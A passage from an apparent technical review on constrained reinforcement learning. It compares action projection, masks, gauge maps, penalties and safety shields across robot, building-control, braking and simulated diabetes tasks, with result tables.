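Many algorithms for continuous actions train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the actor is deterministic (it always gives the same output in the same state), training moves its output in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

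Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compare two ways of adding a projection to this process. An environment-side filter counts as part of the outside world. The critic evaluates raw outputs and has to discover the filter's effect from experience. A policy-side filter is the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates executed actions, and the training algorithm differentiates through the projection:

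$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial \bar a}\cdot\frac{\partial \bar a}{\partial a}.$$

Both versions suffer from action aliasing. Suppose that the robot may move at up to 1 metre per second, the best speed is 0.4, and the reward is $-(\bar a - 0.4)^2$. Outputs of 1.2 and 5 are both executed as 1 and give a reward of −0.36. An environment-side critic that has learned this correctly has zero slope above 1. With a policy-side filter, the critic's slope at the executed action is −1.2, which correctly favours a lower speed. But $\partial \bar a/\partial a$ is zero, because changing the output from 5 to 4.9 leaves the executed speed at 1. In both cases, the policy gets no signal to slow down. Without the filter, the critic's slope at 5 would be −9.2, but the robot would have to drive at 5 metres per second to learn it.

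With several motors, projection removes only the part of the gradient that is perpendicular to the boundary. Under the shared power limit, the outputs (1.5, 0.5) and (2, 1) both become (1, 0). A gradient that would reduce both motors' power equally therefore disappears, while one that would raise the first motor's power and lower the second's by the same amount passes through unchanged. If the output is projected onto a corner where two limits meet, a two-motor system loses the whole gradient.

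If the best speed were 3, the robot would already be executing the best allowed action, and aliasing would not affect its performance. But, as with a mask, aliasing would still matter if someone removed the filter, because outputs of 1.2 and 5 would then have very different effects.

Random outputs can help. If they have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about a third fall below 1, and their rewards show that slower is better. With a mean of 5 and the same standard deviation, practically none fall below 1.

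In evolutionary computation, the filter makes the encoding redundant, because many codes stand for one solution. Redundancy can be harmless in an evolutionary algorithm, and Davis even saw an advantage in it. A large enough random mutation can move a candidate out of the flat region without a slope to follow, but gradient training needs a slope at the current output. The problem is therefore closer to Jakob's objection to giving every forbidden candidate zero fitness, which is that the search gets no information about the direction of the boundary.

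### Environment-side and policy-side filters compared

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same optimal values when the allowed set is convex. In both, the policy produces an output, the projection turns it into an allowed action, and the system responds. The versions differ only in whether the projection counts as part of the policy or part of the world. The training updates are also identical for a class of algorithms with random outputs and a critic that evaluates only states.

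With deterministic policies, the updates differ, and aliasing is worse for the policy-side version because its gradient is exactly zero, however accurate the critic is. An environment-side critic is completely flat only if it is perfect, and a real critic's errors may leave a slope that happens to be useful.

Markgraf and colleagues tested both versions on balancing a pendulum, stabilising a simulated drone, steering around obstacles, and running a battery and heat pump in a building. They also tried three remedies, all of which penalise the correction, usually by

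$$\kappa\,\lVert a - \bar a\rVert^2.$$

An environment-side filter can subtract this penalty from the reward. A policy-side filter can add it directly to the training loss, or train a second critic to predict the total future penalty. The table gives the average test returns (higher is better) of deterministic policies, using the best of four weights for each remedy.

| Version | Pendulum | Drone | Obstacles | Building |
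|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment-side | −11.5 | −49.4 | −34.2 | −16.1 |
| Environment-side, reward penalty | −13.2 | −42.8 | −32.7 | −18.7 |
| Policy-side | −10.5 | −66.3 | −51.3 | −26.5 |
| Policy-side, loss penalty | −8.1 | −49.3 | −26.1 | −13.6 |
| Policy-side, penalty critic | −7.5 | −44.3 | −31.0 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the policy-side version did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because some of its training runs failed to converge. Either remedy improved it on every task. The table makes the remedies look somewhat better than they are, since each had four chances to do well and the unmodified versions had one. The policy-side versions also took about 4 to 12 times as long to train, because differentiating through the projection takes a lot of computation.

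The projection is faster to calculate in some systems. *Hard Constraints, Smooth Gradients* (2026), which trains policies for inventory control, splits the projection into separate problems that a computer can solve in parallel. The time per step then depends on the largest of these problems instead of the total number of actions.

### Combining exclusion with a penalty

In these remedies, the filter blocks every action it classes as forbidden, and the penalty restores the missing gradient. With $\kappa = 1$, the penalty slope is 8 at an output of 5 and 0.4 at 1.2, so training moves the policy's output back towards 1. If the penalty is too weak, learning suffers, but the filter still blocks the same actions.

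The penalty weight therefore does not have to exceed a shadow price. If the limit is 1, a policy that outputs 5 executes the same action as one that outputs 1, but only the first is penalised. For a deterministic policy that can represent the best allowed actions, any positive weight leaves the best executed behaviour unchanged.

In practice, the penalty weight still mattered a great deal. On the pendulum, the deterministic environment-side policy averaged −11.5 without a penalty and −45.5 with a weight of 2. Policies with random outputs averaged −177 without a penalty, −24.6 with a weight of 0.5 and −156 with a weight of 2. Since the penalty doesn't change the optimum in the deterministic case, it probably worsened the result there by disrupting learning. Policies with random outputs also have a reason to avoid the boundary, because some of their outputs will cross it and incur the penalty.

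Another limitation of the penalty added directly to the loss is that it disappears at the boundary, so it can push an output of 5 towards 1 but not on to 0.4. The penalty critic can push the output further because it takes later corrections into account. For example, an allowed action that takes the robot close to the wall may lead to many corrections. Markgraf and colleagues found that the penalty critic did better on the pendulum, drone and building tasks, where good performance and safety mostly coincide, while the loss penalty did better among obstacles, where the best allowed action is usually on the boundary.

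The number of corrections shows how much a policy depends on its filter, which the return alone does not reveal. In the drone task, the environment-side filter corrected the policy 194 times per episode on average without a penalty and 46 times with a penalty weight of 2. The policy-side version with the loss penalty needed 193 corrections per episode at its best weight, and its return was similar to the unpenalised environment-side version's.

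A larger penalty did not always reduce the number of corrections. When there were obstacles, policies with random outputs needed 57 corrections per episode without a penalty and 100 with a penalty weight of 1, while their average return fell from −19.5 to −50.2. The penalty depends on the size of each correction, so many small corrections can still give a small total penalty. This may explain part of the increase, but it does not explain why the policies performed so much worse.

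### Mapping every output into the allowed set

An alternative is to convert every raw output into an allowed action, so that no output is forbidden in the first place. Tabas and Zhang use a formula called the gauge map. The network produces a list of numbers $v$, each between −1 and 1, and the system executes

$$a = r + \frac{\lVert v\rVert_\infty}{\gamma(v)}\, v,$$

where $r$ is a known safe action and $\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ is the size of the largest number in $v$. The value $\gamma(v)$ is the factor by which the allowed set, measured from $r$, would have to grow or shrink for $v$ to lie on its edge. When $v$ is zero, the system executes $r$.

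For convex sets, this is the same formula as the decoder of Kozieł and Michalewicz, in which $1/\lVert v\rVert_\infty$ was $t_{\max}$ and $1/\gamma(v)$ was $\tau_{\max}$. Tabas and Zhang compute the reference point $r$ from a simple linear controller that they already know to be safe, so they do not have to search for it at random. *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks* (2022) uses the gauge map without such a controller and adds a separate step to find $r$.

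In the earlier example, the allowed actions at $s = 0.9$ ran from −0.5 to −0.1. If the safe controller chooses −0.2, outputs of −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1 become −0.5, −0.35, −0.15 and −0.1. Each output gives a different action, so there is no aliasing. As with the decoder, the stretching is uneven, and the same change in the output moves the action three times as far below −0.2 as above it. The gradient can also weaken, because the function that keeps outputs between −1 and 1 flattens near those limits.

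Tabas and Zhang tested the method on a simulated power grid with three generators and three controllable power sources. The generators' rotor angles had to stay within 0.1 radians of their target. A policy trained with a penalty exceeded the limit early in training, stayed within it by the end, and exceeded it again when tested with new disturbances. The policy with the gauge map stayed within the limit throughout and cost less to run than the linear controller.

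This is a useful example of a penalised policy that looked safe in training but was not. However, Tabas and Zhang set the penalty weight by hand and show individual runs, not failure rates. Their experiment also used the same linear grid model and the same set of possible disturbances as their safety calculation, so it does not test what happens when the model is wrong. For a nonlinear system, their method must treat the difference from the linear model as an extra disturbance, which shrinks the set of allowed actions.

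### Masks for continuous actions

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, propose three related methods. One of them, the ray mask, also moves each output along a straight line, but the line starts from the centre of the allowed set. For the robot at 8 metres, the possible speeds run from −5 to 5, the allowed ones from −5 to 1, and the centre is −2. An output of 5 becomes 1, and 1.2 becomes −0.63, so the two are no longer aliases. But an output of 0 becomes −1.14, although standing still was allowed and projection would have kept it at 0. With the ray mask, the same output can produce different speeds in different places, and the policy has to learn this.

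The generator mask represents the allowed set as a zonotope, a shape built by adding several line segments to a centre. The policy chooses a position on each segment, and a matrix multiplication turns these choices into an action. This is fast, but several combinations of choices can produce the same action. The gradient can still move the action in any direction the segments cover, so this redundancy does not block learning the way projection does.

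Like a mask for discrete actions, the distributional mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero. The remaining distribution has no simple formula for sampling, so the program takes a random walk through the allowed set before choosing each action. The exact gradient is also too difficult to compute, so Stolz and colleagues ignore part of it.

They compared masked agents to an ordinary agent and to one in which they replaced each forbidden action with a random allowed one. The table shows average returns after training.

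| Method | Obstacle avoidance | Drone, two dimensions | Drone, three dimensions | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1.2 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

In the obstacle task, the unmasked agent received a penalty of 100 for a collision, but still collided in example runs after training. On the drone tasks, random replacement did about as well as the masks, so excluding forbidden actions seems to have mattered more there than the method of excluding them.

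The walking robot had a limit on total motor power, and an episode ended as soon as an unmasked agent exceeded it. Over 92 per cent of possible actions exceeded the limit, so that agent learned almost nothing. When the researchers removed the limit, an ordinary agent achieved an average return of 2,178, slightly more than with the ray mask, but only 0.05 per cent of its actions would have stayed within the limit. The generator mask's lower return may be due to redundancy, since the policy had to choose 36 numbers to control six motors.

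Neither Tabas and Zhang nor Stolz and colleagues compared their mappings with projection, so their results do not show which helps a policy learn better. The mappings avoid differentiating through an optimisation problem, but computing the allowed set can still take a long time. In Stolz and colleagues' obstacle task, training took about 0.05 hours without a mask, 0.7 with the generator mask and 0.87 with the ray mask. For their walking robot, whose power limit never changed, the corresponding times were 0.35, 0.56 and 0.96 hours. They left out the distributional mask because it would have needed about 60 hours.

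All three masks require a convex allowed set, and the ray mask also needs the set's centre and boundary. A vehicle that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right has two separate ranges of allowed steering angles, with a forbidden range between them. This set is not convex, so the designer has to give up one side or choose between them before applying the mask. Kozieł and Michalewicz's decoder could join the separate ranges end to end, but a small change in the policy's output could then switch the vehicle from one side of the obstacle to the other.

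## Trials that change only how the requirement is imposed

Comparisons between exclusion and penalties are rarely fair, because a designer can exclude an action only if they know it is forbidden. An agent with a mask or projection is therefore usually given a model, while a penalised agent has to learn which actions are forbidden by trial and error. In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game, for example, this extra information may explain much of the masked agents' advantage. Krasowski and colleagues point out that even two kinds of hard constraint are difficult to compare, because both need a safety check that they can use efficiently.

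A fairer trial uses the same model in every version and changes only what happens to a forbidden action. Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) came close to this in their heating and ventilation study, *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*

### The building-control task

Chen and colleagues used the simulator from the Smart Buildings Challenge, a 2026 competition in which one controller has to run buildings it has never encountered. Every five minutes, the controller sets the airflow and heating for each zone of a building. The simulator scores each step by

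$$0.6\,c + 0.2\,e + 0.2\,g,$$

where $c$ is comfort loss, $e$ is energy cost and $g$ is carbon emissions, so lower scores are better. Comfort loss is the share of productivity that occupants lose when a zone's temperature leaves its comfort band. It grows linearly for the first five degrees outside the band and quadratically after that.

Chen and colleagues treat staying inside the band as the requirement, and energy and carbon as the costs. The requirement concerns the temperature, so excluding an action takes a model that predicts the temperature it will produce. Theirs is

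$$T' = \frac{T + d + \gamma\,(G\,T_s + H)}{1 + \gamma G}.$$

Here $T$ is the zone's temperature now and $T'$ its temperature five minutes later. The controller chooses the airflow $G$, the temperature of the supplied air $T_s$ and the heat from the zone's heating coil $H$. While it runs, it estimates the drift $d$, due to things like weather and sunlight, and the zone's responsiveness $\gamma$.

Suppose a zone is at 20 degrees, the bottom of its band, with $d = -0.5$, $\gamma = 0.001$, $G = 100$ and $T_s = 20$. With 500 watts of heat, it stays at 20. With the heating off, it falls about 0.45 degrees below the band, which saves 1,100 watts per degree of violation. If the objective is only to minimise heating power, this is the shadow price of the requirement. In a zone that responds half as strongly to heat, the shadow price is 2,100 watts per degree, so a penalty that is large enough for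 one building may be too small for another.

### A planner with a hard constraint or a penalty

Chen and colleagues first tested a planner that uses the model to search for the lowest-power action for the next five minutes. With the hard constraint, it considers only actions that the model predicts will keep every zone in its band. With the penalty, it considers all actions and adds a linear penalty of $w$ watts per degree outside the band. Both versions used the same model and search method.

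They ran both for 30 days in each of 30 training scenarios, which covered six buildings in five climates. They also generated 48 new buildings, some in a climate absent from the training scenarios. The table gives average scores per step in thousandths, with the part due to comfort in brackets.

| Planner | Training scenarios | Unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
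| Penalty, $w$ = 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty, $w$ = 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Penalty, $w$ = 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Penalty, $w$ = 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

The largest weight gave the same results as the hard constraint, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. With a weight of 3,000, the planner's energy use and carbon emissions on the training scenarios were 3 per cent lower than with the hard constraint, but its comfort loss was more than six times as high. With a weight of 1,000, it did almost nothing to maintain comfort.

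The hard constraint did not eliminate comfort loss. It applies to the predicted temperature, which is only approximate. Also, in some situations, such as warming a cold building in the morning, no available action can bring a zone into its band within five minutes.

A designer who tuned the weight on the training scenarios would have chosen 10,000, which scored 0.2 per cent better than the hard constraint. On the unseen buildings, the same weight scored 3.9 per cent worse. It was 11.6 per cent worse in Phoenix, 4.9 per cent in Minneapolis and 3.8 per cent in Fairbanks, but there was no difference in Atlanta, Denver or Singapore. Only 6 of the 48 buildings scored more than 1 per cent worse. On the competition's hidden test buildings, the two planners scored almost the same.

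A weight of 100,000 would have avoided the problem with almost no downside. The planner solves each five-minute problem almost exactly, so a very large weight does not disrupt it as it can disrupt training. For this planner, the advantage of the hard constraint is that nobody has to choose a weight.

### When the penalty wins

Chen and colleagues converted the shadow price to the units of the score to compare it with the competition's comfort weight of 0.6. On the training scenarios, lowering $w$ from 10,000 to 3,000 raised the comfort loss $c$ by 1.47 thousandths and reduced the weighted cost of energy and carbon by 0.22 thousandths, a saving of about 0.15 per unit of comfort loss. The comfort weight is about 3.9 times that saving by their unrounded figures, so the saving did not make up for the lost comfort.

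They then re-scored the same runs with less weight on comfort, which is a valid test because the planner does not use the competition's score. With a comfort weight of 0.2, the hard constraint still did as well as the best penalty. The penalty with $w$ = 3,000 did 1.8 per cent better than the hard constraint at a comfort weight of 0.06 and 2.5 per cent better at 0.02. At 0.006, the penalty with $w$ = 1,000 did 28 per cent better. At these three lowest weights, the hard constraint made the planner give up more for comfort than the comfort was worth.

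The estimate of 0.15 is an average over one interval, and the saving per unit shrinks as the planner gives up more comfort. In the table, lowering the weight from 3,000 to 1,000 saved only about 0.015 per unit, so a weight of 1,000 was best only when comfort was worth less than that.

Whether to use a hard constraint therefore depends on how important the requirement is. A slightly cold office may be acceptable in exchange for lower emissions. If no saving could justify breaking a rule, as with many safety rules, a penalty is never the better choice.

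### Three ways to train the same policy

Chen and colleagues also trained policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient algorithm. The same small network chose the airflow and heating for every zone, while the planner's search chose the building-wide settings. They compared three versions:

- With the fixed penalty, the reward was the negative of the competition score, so comfort had a weight of 0.6.
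- In the Lagrangian version, training adjusted a multiplier on the comfort term, starting from 1.
- In the projected version, the program replaced each action with the nearest one predicted to keep the zone in its band. The reward was the same as with the fixed penalty.

All three networks received the model's predictions of how far each zone would end up outside its band. The information they had therefore differed much less than usual, although only the projected version used the model to block actions.

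They trained each version three times for 400,000 steps, which is about 46 months of simulated time. They trained each version twice more for 1.2 million steps, then restarted the optimiser and continued to 3 million. The tests covered one week in each of four held-out combinations of building and climate. The table again gives the average loss per step in thousandths, with the comfort part in brackets.

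| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Lagrangian | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

At the first test, comfort loss with projection was about 1/150 of that with either penalty. Over the next 100,000 steps, about half of the penalised policies' improvement came from learning to keep zones comfortable. The projected policy already did this, so it improved on energy and carbon instead. After 400,000 steps, it still had the lowest average loss, but the runs overlapped so much that only the difference in comfort was clear.

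By 3 million steps, the Lagrangian policy had the lowest total loss, which is the competition's score, with 21 and 35 in its two runs compared with 58 and 56 for the projected policy. But it was still worse at meeting the requirement, with a comfort loss about 12 times as high as the projected policy's. Its comfort loss had also risen since 1.2 million steps, even though comfort loss in training kept falling.

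The projected policy began to get worse after about 1.3 million steps, but only on energy and carbon. The same thing happened in the training scenarios, so unfamiliar buildings cannot explain it. Chen and colleagues also doubt that restarting the optimiser was responsible, because the decline was gradual. They doubt that exploration was responsible either, because the policy's actions were becoming less random. They tentatively suggest that the algorithm credited the action the policy proposed, while the building received the projected one. This would be a form of action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues found in experiments that penalising the size of each correction often helped with that problem, but Chen and colleagues did not try this.

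The policy trained with a fixed penalty never learned to meet the requirement reliably. The penalty's weight was well above the estimated shadow price, so its optimum should have been close to the constrained optimum, and the failure probably lies in the training. Chen and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak, because all zones shared one reward and a violation in one zone barely changed it. In the Lagrangian version, the multiplier rose to between 19 and 30 within 400,000 steps, which strengthened the signal. Chen and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty of that size, so the results do not show whether the policy needed a changing weight or just a larger one.

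All the policies scored much worse than the planner. On the competition's hidden buildings, the planner with the hard constraint scored 0.0119. The policies saved at 1.2 million steps scored 0.0354 with the Lagrangian method, 0.0499 with projection and 0.0585 with the fixed penalty.

### When no allowed action exists

A hard constraint needs a fallback for when every available action breaks it. Chen and colleagues gave their two constrained controllers different fallbacks. The planner first minimises the violation and then the cost, as it would if violations carried an infinitely large penalty. If a building is too cold to reach its temperature band in time, the planner therefore heats it as effectively as it can.

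The projected policy's action reaches the building unchanged. If the policy proposes too little heat, the building gets too little, just when it is furthest from meeting the requirement. The only safeguard left is what the policy has learned from the comfort term in its reward, and a policy trained behind a projection may have learned little from that term.

Penalties have an advantage in any system that can reach a state with no allowed action. They need no separate fallback, because a smaller violation always scores better than a larger one. A designer can combine exclusion with penalties, as in the planner, by excluding violations when possible and minimising them otherwise.

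### The same safety check as an override or a penalty

A second study makes a similar comparison for machines that have to stay balanced. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies to choose both an action and how long to hold it before checking the machine again. Longer intervals reduce communication and computing, but the machine may tip too far before the next check.

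Before each action, a program predicts the machine's angle at the next check. In one version, if the predicted angle exceeds a limit, a simple backup controller takes over and uses the shortest interval. In the Lagrangian version, the same prediction only triggers a penalty. The table shows the average interval in seconds and the share of time that the Lagrangian policy spent beyond the limit, averaged over three training runs. The first three columns of results are for the best policy saved during training, and the last column is for the final policy.

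| Task | Interval, override | Interval, Lagrangian | Beyond limit, best | Beyond limit, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 | 0.304 | 8.0% | 43.5% |
| Pole on a cart | 0.308 | 0.149 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Drone, two dimensions | 0.281 | 0.188 | 35.4% | 59.4% |

The policies with the override did better on both measures. Haroon and colleagues conclude that the override let the policy commit to long intervals, while the penalty made it hedge. *FAITH* (2026), a paper on safety filters for complex systems, describes the general problem that when safety is part of the training objective, an update that improves safety can undo progress on the task.

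The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the policy with the override also lost 100 points each time the backup took over, so the trial tests an override with a penalty against a penalty alone. Haroon and colleagues also list the override's violations as zero "by construction", but their proof shows only that the backup brings a simplified model of the machine closer to balance overall. They acknowledge that a single angle could still grow for a short time.

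On a more complex drone task in three dimensions, the advantage disappeared. Neither method had any violations in testing, and the Lagrangian policy's interval was slightly longer, about 0.31 seconds compared with 0.30. Each method was trained only once, and both used a second learning algorithm, which rewards varied actions. Haroon and colleagues think this algorithm kept the policy away from the limit. On the three simpler tasks, they tested the Lagrangian method only with the first algorithm, so some of the gap there may be due to the algorithm rather than the penalty.

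### Benchmarks of hard constraints

Two broader benchmarks compare several ways of excluding actions, but neither includes a learner that relies on a penalty alone. Krasowski and colleagues tested masking, projecting and replacing forbidden actions on a pendulum and a drone, using the same set of safe states for all three methods and training each combination ten times. The unconstrained agents were rewarded for staying near a target but received no separate penalty for leaving the safe set.

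The next table covers four of the five algorithms tested on the drone. It gives the average reward after training, where higher is better, and the unconstrained agent's violation rate. TD3 and SAC both train an actor and a critic. "With penalty" means the agent also lost reward whenever the program changed its action.

| Algorithm | Violation rate, unconstrained | Unconstrained | Random replacement | Replacement with penalty | Projection | Projection with penalty |
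|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | 94% | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| PPO, discrete actions | 0% | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.11 | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| TD3 | 95% | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.22 |
| SAC | 96% | −0.88 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.19 |

None of the constrained agents left the safe set, and the constraint also led to much higher rewards for three of the algorithms. But with discrete actions, the unconstrained PPO agent had no violations in testing and did as well as the best constrained agent. An agent can therefore behave safely in familiar conditions even if forbidden actions aren't excluded, but whether it does depends heavily on the algorithm.

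On average across the five algorithms, the penalty raised rewards and led to fewer corrections for both replacement and projection, though the table shows that it did not help in every case. Krasowski and colleagues found projection harder to use than replacement. Projection tends to put the system at the edge of the safe set, which leaves fewer allowed actions at the next step, and small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a solution.

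In *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023), Kasaura, Miura and colleagues compared 13 algorithms on four simulated robots, with limits on quantities such as total motor power. They trained each algorithm ten times under each limit. Every algorithm turned the policy's output into an allowed action, so the benchmark measures returns and training time, not violations.

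A simple filter in the environment, with a critic that evaluates the policy's raw outputs, did surprisingly well. Adding a penalty for forbidden outputs raised its average return under 10 of 12 limits with TD3 and 9 of 12 with SAC, though many of the differences were small. Training the critic on projected actions while ignoring the projection in the policy's updates could fail badly. On one robot-arm task, its average return was −4.7, compared with 17.8 for the simple filter and 19.7 for the filter with the penalty. Differentiating through the projection took much longer and was not clearly better.

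The results of both benchmarks therefore support combining exclusion with a penalty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) similarly recommends using penalties to shape behaviour in training and a hard filter when the system acts.

### Does exclusion lower the best possible return?

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that exclusion need not limit what a safe policy can achieve, although Chen and colleagues' projected policy declined. The theorem concerns a perfect filter, which changes an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever. The filter leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the learner can still find the best one, and no filtered policy can do better because all of them are safe. The best return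 with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, as long as the same filter stays in place after training.

In simulated robot tasks, Oh and colleagues' filtered agents committed no violations during training, and their final performance matched or exceeded that of unfiltered agents. But the theorem guarantees that training will reach the optimum only for algorithms that would reach it without a filter, and PPO with a neural network is not generally guaranteed to do so. The theorem is therefore compatible with the decline that Chen and colleagues observed. Their projection was also an imperfect filter, because it relied on an approximate model that predicted only five minutes ahead.

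### Exclusion without a ready-made model

Another way to make the comparison fairer is to have the excluding agent learn what is forbidden. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mask that improves during training. The agent's violation rate was highest at the start, when the mask was still inaccurate, and then fell to near zero. It stayed below the rates of ordinary PPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO throughout. Exclusion can therefore reduce violations even when the mask has to be learned, but it cannot guarantee that the agent avoids forbidden actions early in training, when the policy is also most likely to try something dangerous.

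Projection has the same weakness when nobody can write down the allowed set exactly. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested several methods on such tasks and counted the episodes that ended in a violation despite projection. None did on the easiest task, but some did on harder ones. The paper's own method had the fewest such episodes on every task except one, where a competing method had fewer but earned a much lower return.

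## Tests under distribution shift

Most of the experiments described so far tested policies in their training conditions or similar ones. The building-control trial was an exception, where the penalty weight that did best on the training scenarios did worse than the hard constraint on unseen buildings. Other researchers have tested policies on new patients, altered physics, new obstacle layouts and rules absent during training.

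### What can change

The example in the table is a car that must not hit the vehicle in front. One version has a policy trained with penalties to keep its distance, and the other has a safety filter.

| What changed | Example | Penalty-trained policy | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The states met | Unfamiliar traffic, same car and road | May fail, because its caution may not extend to new states | Holds if its model and sensors are still right |
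| The dynamics | A wet road lengthens the braking distance | May fail | Fails if the filter still uses the dry-road model |
| The observations | A sensor overstates the gap | May fail | Fails, because the filter checks the wrong gap |
| The availability of an allowed action | Another car cuts in too close to avoid | Fails, but may have learned to reduce the damage | Fails, and the damage depends on the fallback |
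| The policy's behaviour once its actions are altered | Corrections take the car to places where the policy never learned to drive | Unaffected, because nothing alters its actions | May hold while the car fails to reach its destination |

Only the first kind of change clearly favours exclusion. When the dynamics or observations change, both versions can fail because they depend on facts that are no longer true. The last problem arises only with exclusion. Removing a mask causes the reverse problem, as with the strategy-game agents that chose invalid units without one.

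A single event can involve several of these changes. A new arrangement of obstacles, for example, creates unfamiliar states, but it may also hide some obstacles from the sensors and leave gaps too narrow for any allowed action.

### Braking on a wet road

A car moving at 10 metres per second with braking of 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop, by the same formula as for the robot near the wall, $v^2/(2b)$. A filter using this formula lets the car keep its speed until the gap shrinks to 10 metres, then brakes fully.

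If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 20 metres. The filter still permits a gap of 10 metres, so the car hits the obstacle at

$$\sqrt{10^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 10} \approx 7.1 \text{ metres per second}.$$

Halfway through the braking, the car is 5 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 8.7 metres per second. Even the dry-road formula now gives a stopping distance of 7.5 metres, so no available action passes the check. Detecting the problem now doesn't help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. The filter has worked as designed, but an error in the dynamics has led the car into this state.

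A sensor error can have a similar effect on a dry road. If the sensor overstates the gap by 3 metres, the car starts braking 7 metres from the obstacle and hits it at 5.5 metres per second.

A policy that learned from penalties on dry roads might do no better. If training rewards fast journeys, the policy has a reason to brake as late as a dry road allows. Even if it learned to start braking 12 metres from the obstacle, to allow for small errors, it would still hit the obstacle at 6.3 metres per second on the wet road. Training on both kinds of road could teach it to brake earlier in the rain, if it can detect rain.

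The filter's designer could instead assume braking of 2.5 m/s² at all times. The filter would then require 20 metres on every road, so it would forbid gaps of 10 to 20 metres, which are safe in the dry. On ice, where braking might be only 1 m/s², the car would need 50 metres and this filter would fail too.

### New patients

In diabetes care, the response to insulin varies from patient to patient, and a controller cannot observe it directly. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether policies that meet a safety constraint on one simulated patient still meet it on others.

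Every five minutes, a policy could recommend a dose of insulin, a meal, both or neither. The aim was to keep blood glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Very low glucose is more immediately dangerous than high glucose, so the cost function penalised it more heavily. The main measure was time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stayed between these limits.

The researchers trained eight algorithms that limit an expected total cost. Some use a Lagrange multiplier, and others project each policy update so that it respects the constraint. None of the eight checks individual actions after training. The study covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 with and without a pump, each in children, adolescents and adults. For each of these nine combinations, the researchers trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others for a simulated week.

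Average time in range under PPO-Lag, a Lagrangian version of PPO, fell from 85 per cent on the training patients to 75 per cent on the new ones. Six other algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points. The eighth, PCPO, reached only 37 per cent on its training patients, so the shift did not cause its failure.

Training on one patient makes such a drop likely, and policies trained on a varied group might have lost less. The results show that meeting a constraint on one patient is weak evidence that a policy will meet it on another, but they don't rule out that penalties could teach a policy to handle different patients.

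Hard rules also affected these results. The simulator rejected any insulin dose when measured glucose was below 70 and required at least an hour between doses. These rules could not prevent every episode of low glucose because insulin from an earlier dose keeps working after the simulator starts rejecting new ones, so a check on the current state can come too late, as with the car.

### Two shields for the same policies

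Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of shield to the trained policies. The predictive shield fits a learned model to the patient's own data and uses it to forecast glucose for several candidate actions. It then lowers the probability of any candidate whose forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180 mg/dL.

The fixed-rule shield makes no forecasts. If glucose is below 70 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and forces the patient to eat. If glucose is below 100 and falling, it blocks insulin. If glucose is above 250, it forces an insulin dose unless too much earlier insulin is still active.

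The table shows the results for PPO-Lag on unseen patients, averaged over the age groups. All figures are percentages.

| Diabetes type | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | None | 78.7 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Type 1 | Fixed rules | 73.2 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Type 1 | Predictive | 85.8 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Type 2, pump | None | 80.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Type 2, pump | Fixed rules | 72.6 | 3.7 | 10.4 |
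| Type 2, pump | Predictive | 93.6 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Type 2, no pump | None | 77.6 | 17.4 | 0.3 |
| Type 2, no pump | Fixed rules | 76.8 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| Type 2, no pump | Predictive | 81.8 | 9.4 | 1.8 |

The predictive shield increased time in range most for PPO-Lag in type 2 diabetes with a pump, by about 14 points. Without a pump, PPO-Lag gained about 4 points, and two other algorithms gained less than 1.

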